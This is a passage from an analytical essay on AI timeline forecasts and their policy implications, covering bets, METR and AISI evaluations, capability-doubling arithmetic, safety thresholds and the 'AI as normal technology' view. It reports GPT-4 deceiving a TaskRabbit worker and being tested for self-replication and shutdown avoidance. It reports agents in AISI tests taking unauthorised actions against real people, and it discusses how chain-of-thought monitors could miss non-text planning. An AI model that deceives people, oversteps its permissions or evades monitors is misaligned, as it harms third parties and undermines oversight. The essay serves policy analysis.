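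The survey suggests that the two groups make similar predictions about benchmarks, or at least equally good ones. People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that general AI is decades away. He disagrees with *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland mainly about how much benchmarks mean, and less about how fast scores will rise.

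The AI Futures Project predicted 2025 fairly well, but that does not establish when general AI will arrive. In December 2025, its revised *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group had become less confident that AI would speed up research before then. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his own median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group was saying that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, looked likely in 2027. Zvi thought the change went in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. He also asked why they had needed METR to tell them what the companies were already saying. The group's forecasts had moved by years, although its estimate of the pace had changed only from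 65% to 75%.

Bets can be more informative if the two sides choose tasks on which they disagree. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Elon Musk to a bet on the future of AI (*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*), but he never accepted. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, including following a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. A collection of separate, narrow systems like AlphaFold wouldn't count.

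Three of the ten tasks are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy discovery. Brundage needs AI to complete eight tasks, so it must manage at least one of these three even if it does the other seven. He also gave Marcus ten-to-one odds, so the bet makes financial sense for him only if he is at least 91% confident of winning. In January 2025, 54 people on the public forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. A win for Marcus would show much less, because very few people could do eight of the ten tasks either.

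*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) directly tests AI's economic effects. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, real US output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year, compared with its earlier peak. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so they break even on average if their chance of winning is 20%. Growth that fast would be very hard to explain if AI were still useful only in a few fields. General AI might still exist by then without such growth, because companies could take years to build the necessary factories and change their working practices.

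## What each view implies for risk

Governments and companies have to decide how to prepare for AI long before anyone knows which view is right. People who think GPT-4-style progress leads to general AI worry mainly about systems that don't exist yet, so they expect reassuring tests of today's models to become outdated. People who see language models as a narrow advance worry more about what others will do with existing systems.

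### How long a safe verdict lasts

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR, test whether early versions could copy themselves to new servers, acquire money or computing power, and avoid shutdown. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the Center put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, then gave it tasks such as setting up a language model on a new server, hiding its traces and tricking a particular person with a fraudulent email. GPT-4 once asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and claimed to have a vision impairment. But the Center found GPT-4 ineffective at all three abilities it was testing for.

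That finding was limited because the Center couldn't train the model further for these tasks and never tested the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. After the release, anyone could also write better software around GPT-4 or give it new tools.

GPT-4 was also poor at hacking. Outside experts found that it could explain some security flaws but did badly at writing programs to exploit them. OpenAI judged it no better than existing tools at navigating a network.

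The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this Anthropic model was a step up from earlier ones and the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released earlier in the year, failed every time. The models had to find their own way in because AISI hadn't planted one.

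Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar jump on the company's own set of 226 challenges, where Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

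AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No human defenders were watching the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and a misconfigured router let the models skip the outer layer of defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He added that the simulated network may still have been more secure than many real ones.

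These tests show that OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4's hacking ability no longer describes the best models. None of them repeated the 2023 replication experiment, so they aren't evidence that Astra could survive on its own.

AISI's findings about autonomy have changed even faster. At the end of 2025, the UK government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The earlier statement may have been accurate about the models of 2025.

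### The lead-time calculation

A verdict that expires is a serious problem if the response takes longer than the verdict lasts. Suppose a new rule takes L months from proposal to enforcement, and the ability it concerns doubles every D months. By the time the rule applies, the ability has grown by a factor of

2^(L/D)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, time horizons would grow about 11-fold during a two-year process (3.4 doublings). At the more recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 100-fold (6.7 doublings). The table also includes 19 months, the slow doubling time in the rough calculation from OpenAI's records of real research work.

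| Time until the rule applies | Growth if doubling takes 19 months | 7 months | 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 year | 1.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 2.4-fold | 11-fold | about 100-fold |
| 3 years | 3.7-fold | 35-fold | about 1,000-fold |

If models become dangerous once their horizon reaches a working month, they would become dangerous in April 2027 at the fastest rate in the table. A two-year rule would have had to start in the spring of 2025, when the best horizon was about 1.6 hours. Few people then would have been frightened by a model that could do an hour and a half of programming.

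AISI has tried to measure directly how quickly AI's hacking ability doubles. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The first estimate implies 8-fold growth over two years, and the second implies 34-fold. Judged by the February estimate, a lawmaker who relied on the November figure would have underestimated two-year growth by a factor of four.

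The calculation is a limited guide to risk because a model that can do tasks a hundred times longer isn't a hundred times more dangerous, and nobody knows how long those tasks must be before a given danger begins. Naam would add that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do in real work. If his slower trend is the relevant one, lawmakers have far more time.

His measure, however, suits useful work better than it suits crime. A company needs an agent that succeeds most of the time, because each failure costs it something. A criminal who can attack many targets may need only one success. If an agent succeeds against each organisation with probability p, the chance that it breaks into at least one of n is

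1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 10% success rate would be useless as an employee, but if it tried to break into 20 organisations, it would have an 88% chance of getting into at least one. This assumes the attempts are independent and early failures don't alert the remaining targets. Low reliability therefore protects people's jobs more than it protects society against misuse.

### Abilities that tests miss

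The best measured result can also be lower than the best possible one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described its December findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models behaved in ways it hadn't seen before. Better software, a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the results.

The token budget in a test strongly affects how capable a model appears. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time assumed that each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the December range used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. A tester who stopped each run at 2.5 million tokens would probably have recorded that the model couldn't complete the range.

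The public also sees the best models late. Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have unreleased models that are stronger than the public ones. If a company's best internal model is four months ahead of its public one and abilities double every 3.6 months, the public model has less than half the internal model's abilities.

### Thresholds and safety margins

AI companies have tried to deal with this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger protections, such as tighter security or limits on who can use the model. A company that waits until a test shows a dangerous ability may be too late, because the model gained it sometime after the previous test and protections take time to build. A safety margin means strengthening protections at a lower level of ability.

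The size of the margin follows from the same arithmetic. Let X be the dangerous level, m the number of months between tests, L the number of months it takes to put protections in place, and u the factor by which tests understate ability. The company should act when the measured level reaches

X / (u × 2^((m + L)/D))

Suppose it tests every three months, needs six months to prepare, and uses tests that understate ability by half, so u = 2. With a doubling time of seven months, it should act when measured ability reaches about a fifth of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it should act at about an eleventh.

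In practice nobody knows X, and a margin of eleven will flag many harmless models. If growth slows after a company acts, the company may withhold a useful product for years because of a danger that never occurs. A company with competitors therefore has a strong reason to choose a small margin, or to decide that a borderline model falls just below the threshold.

In August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI paused internal work on it that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's parameters. It also began monitoring all of Astra's agents, including those in training, for risky actions. This is roughly how a threshold should work, although OpenAI chose the threshold, ran many of the tests and decided when the protections were good enough.

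### The calls to slow down

Lawmakers can't easily pass laws ten times faster, so some people want to slow AI instead. The lead-time formula depends only on the ratio L/D, so lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months would have the same effect as passing a law in one year instead of two. Either change would reduce growth before the law passes from 100-fold to 10-fold.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Infobae points out that METR later found Anthropic had roughly doubled its own pace. Amodei may still be sincere, since a company that slows down alone mostly loses its lead. Zvi is less patient and notes that the companies could choose to stop, or that others could stop them. The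 British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told reporters that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that he hoped for a global agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

A slowdown that covers only a few companies wouldn't last long. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the leading companies stopped and other developers continued at the same pace, the others would catch up in about half a year. They might take longer, because they learn a lot from the leaders. But governments that want two years to prepare would still need nearly all developers to agree to slow down.

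Not everyone who expects AI to be transformative wants to slow it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that because AI is so unusual, the West shouldn't slow work on its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. People who believe in the trend think time is short, but they can still differ over whether to use it to reach an agreement or to get ahead.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor have written an influential account of risk for people who doubt that general AI is near. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as organisations learned to use them. Their argument requires only that people stay in control of AI and that it spreads through the economy only as fast as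 institutions adapt to it, so it can hold even if language models aren't narrow in the way AlphaFold is.

They expect most of the harm to come from people and organisations that use AI for their own ends. The harms they list include discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, damage to the free press and concentration of power. They also expect ordinary mistakes, citing a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

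Mistakes like these can become more common as a model improves, because people check it less. Suppose a tool gets 10% of cases wrong, and its users check every answer and catch nine errors in ten. They miss an error in 1% of cases. If a better tool gets only 5% wrong but its users check half the answers, catching errors in those at the same rate, they miss an error in about 2.8% of cases. So even a sceptic about general AI can have reason to worry about rising benchmark scores.

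Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can prevent misuse by making models refuse harmful requests. An attacker who wants to deceive an employee can ask one model to collect public information and another to write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful by itself, and the request for the email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training. AI can also strengthen defences, as when Google added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software.

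Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system acts against its makers' intentions on a vast scale, a speculative risk. They mean that research may show the true risk to be zero. They think it is like the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Better measurement would not eliminate the chance of nuclear war in the same way.

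Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system which took instructions too literally would fail in small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly wouldn't stay in use. AISI's incident partly supports this, since testing revealed the agents' behaviour and AISI contained it within about an hour of finding out, but only after the agents had acted against real people. The argument is also weaker for a system that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, and treat it as an engineering problem that better detection can solve. Someone who trusts the trend will ask whether detection can improve as fast as deception.

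### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They argue that nonproliferation fails completely if someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one, whereas resilience relies on many separate defences. Nonproliferation also leaves many organisations dependent on the same few models, so one flaw affects them all, as happened with the computer worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

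The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but not of danger. They replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They conceded that the slow spread of AI through the economy delays its effects on jobs but not its misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

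Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders can usually keep up with attackers. For years, programs have been far better than people at finding software flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems and paid for much of the tools' development. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions cause harm, and that 15-year-olds brought down major websites in the internet's early years. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be in real danger this time.

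But protecting a hospital also takes time, so the lead-time calculation applies to resilience too. After AISI's December test, Haigh advised organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, take systems off the internet if they don't need it, and disconnect old ones that nobody can update. He acknowledged that none of this was new. Many organisations have had years to follow the advice and haven't. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have done little about resilience, because it needs money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting a few companies needs only an order from the top. If securing the hospitals would take three years, supporters of resilience should want to start before the attacks get worse, which is what people who trust the trend have been asking for.

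### Dangerous tools that aren't general

A narrow system can still be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug-discovery company reported that they had used a program that normally proposes safe medicines to search for toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. The program couldn't hold a conversation or write an essay, and nobody would call it a step towards general AI. The researchers made none of the molecules, and producing a weapon would take much more than a list of candidates.

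Some relatives of AlphaFold, called biological design tools, propose new proteins. Developers build them to design better medicines and vaccines, but the same ability can be misused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by Bengio, reported that nearly a quarter of the leading tools had high potential for misuse, and that developers had released most of those openly.

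Narrow tools like AlphaFold need expert users, which limits the danger. Language models may weaken that limit by helping people without training. In 2023, OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 could save someone researching weapons several hours of searching, but that its answers were often too vague or inaccurate to use. They tested only one model at one time. Even if language models never become general, a fairly good assistant combined with an excellent narrow tool could be more dangerous than either alone.

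Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that people don't learn from text. Governments can therefore intervene, for example by having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and by tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

### General AI by another route

If language models are a dead end, general AI might still arrive by another method. LeCun, who is sure they are a dead end, is working on one. Hinton's worry that digital systems can copy and share what they learn would apply to that method too. So even if the narrow view is correct, the long-run danger is later or less certain, but it still exists.

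If general AI comes from a new kind of system, people might also have less warning. METR and AISI have spent years learning how to measure language models, and a new kind of system could improve quickly while language models did not. Some current safeguards might not carry over. OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought that a model writes before it acts. A system that planned in lists of numbers, as LeCun's JEPA does, would have no text to read.

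On the other hand, a new method might be easier to control, and LeCun thinks his would be. A slower path would also give researchers more years to work on safety in general. But someone who dismisses the risk because GPT-4's successors are like AlphaFold is assuming that nobody will find the missing idea, which is a much stronger claim than saying language models lack it.

### The cost of being wrong

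Each view leads to policies that could do harm if the other view is right.

| Policy | If dangerous AI comes soon | If AI remains a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict powerful models | More time to prepare, provided that most developers comply | Lost benefits, fewer competitors and lasting new state powers |
| Rely on resilience and open access | Defences may come too late, and nobody can recall released models | Wide benefits, with harms that institutions can mostly contain |

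People who trust the trend often argue that the mistake in the bottom left is far worse than the one in the top right. In its simplest form, a precaution that costs C and prevents a share f of a harm H is worth taking if the probability of the harm, p, satisfies

p > C / (f × H)

If the harm would be 100 times as costly as the precaution, and the precaution would prevent half of it, anyone who puts the probability of harm above 2% should take the precaution. So a person could think the sceptics are very probably right and still agree with the trend view on policy.

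Narayanan and Kapoor reject this reasoning, partly because there are no past cases from which to estimate p, and forecasters' guesses differ by factors of ten or more. Their stronger objection is that f could be negative. If restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies and deprive defenders of good tools, they could make a catastrophe more likely, and then no value of p would justify the restrictions. This may be the most important policy disagreement between the two sides. More accurate forecasts of AI progress won't resolve it, because it depends on evidence about how restrictions work in practice.

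History offers some evidence for each side. The US government once treated encryption software as a weapon and investigated a programmer for releasing it. It later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The episode shows that restrictions can be foolish and that governments can undo them. But Kapoor and Narayanan note that terrorism with dynamite led to a lasting expansion of government surveillance. Releasing an open-weight model is harder to reverse than either policy, because people keep their copies.

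The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate sharply. A policy that makes sense in only one of those cases is a gamble. *Radical Optionality* concludes that governments should act now to keep their options open, since waiting for certainty is also risky. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a similar case, assuming a real possibility of AI as significant as the industrial revolution within ten years. A sceptic who gives that a 5% chance could accept the argument, but one who gives it no chance would need other reasons to act, such as the hospitals.

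### What both sides could support

Kapoor and Narayanan name three measures that people on both sides already favour: transparency, independent audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers. Their earlier essay adds protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reports of serious incidents, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government. They call these "no regret" policies because they help whatever AI turns out to be. Improving computer security and screening DNA orders also belong on the list.

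Some of the companies partly agree. OpenAI wants the law to require AI developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Such reports would have let outsiders check the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's study. They would be just as useful to Naam, who complains that Anthropic has published much less than OpenAI.

The two sides still disagree about open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging them because they promote competition and help defenders, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. No compromise can satisfy both aims, because a government must either permit a release or forbid it.

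For other restrictions, lawmakers could pass a rule now that takes effect only if AI reaches a stated level. A sceptic who thinks progress will stall should expect the rule never to apply and to impose very little burden. For people who trust the trend, the rule removes most of the delay before a restriction can take effect. At the fastest rate, ability would grow 1.8-fold in the three months officials might need to activate a finished law, compared with about 100-fold in the two years they might need to write one.

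Such a law would need a reliable trigger, and the two sides would have to agree on it in advance. A benchmark score wouldn't satisfy Marcus, and a measure of economic growth would come far too late for anyone worried about hacking. Testers would also have to keep producing tests the best models can't yet pass. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.
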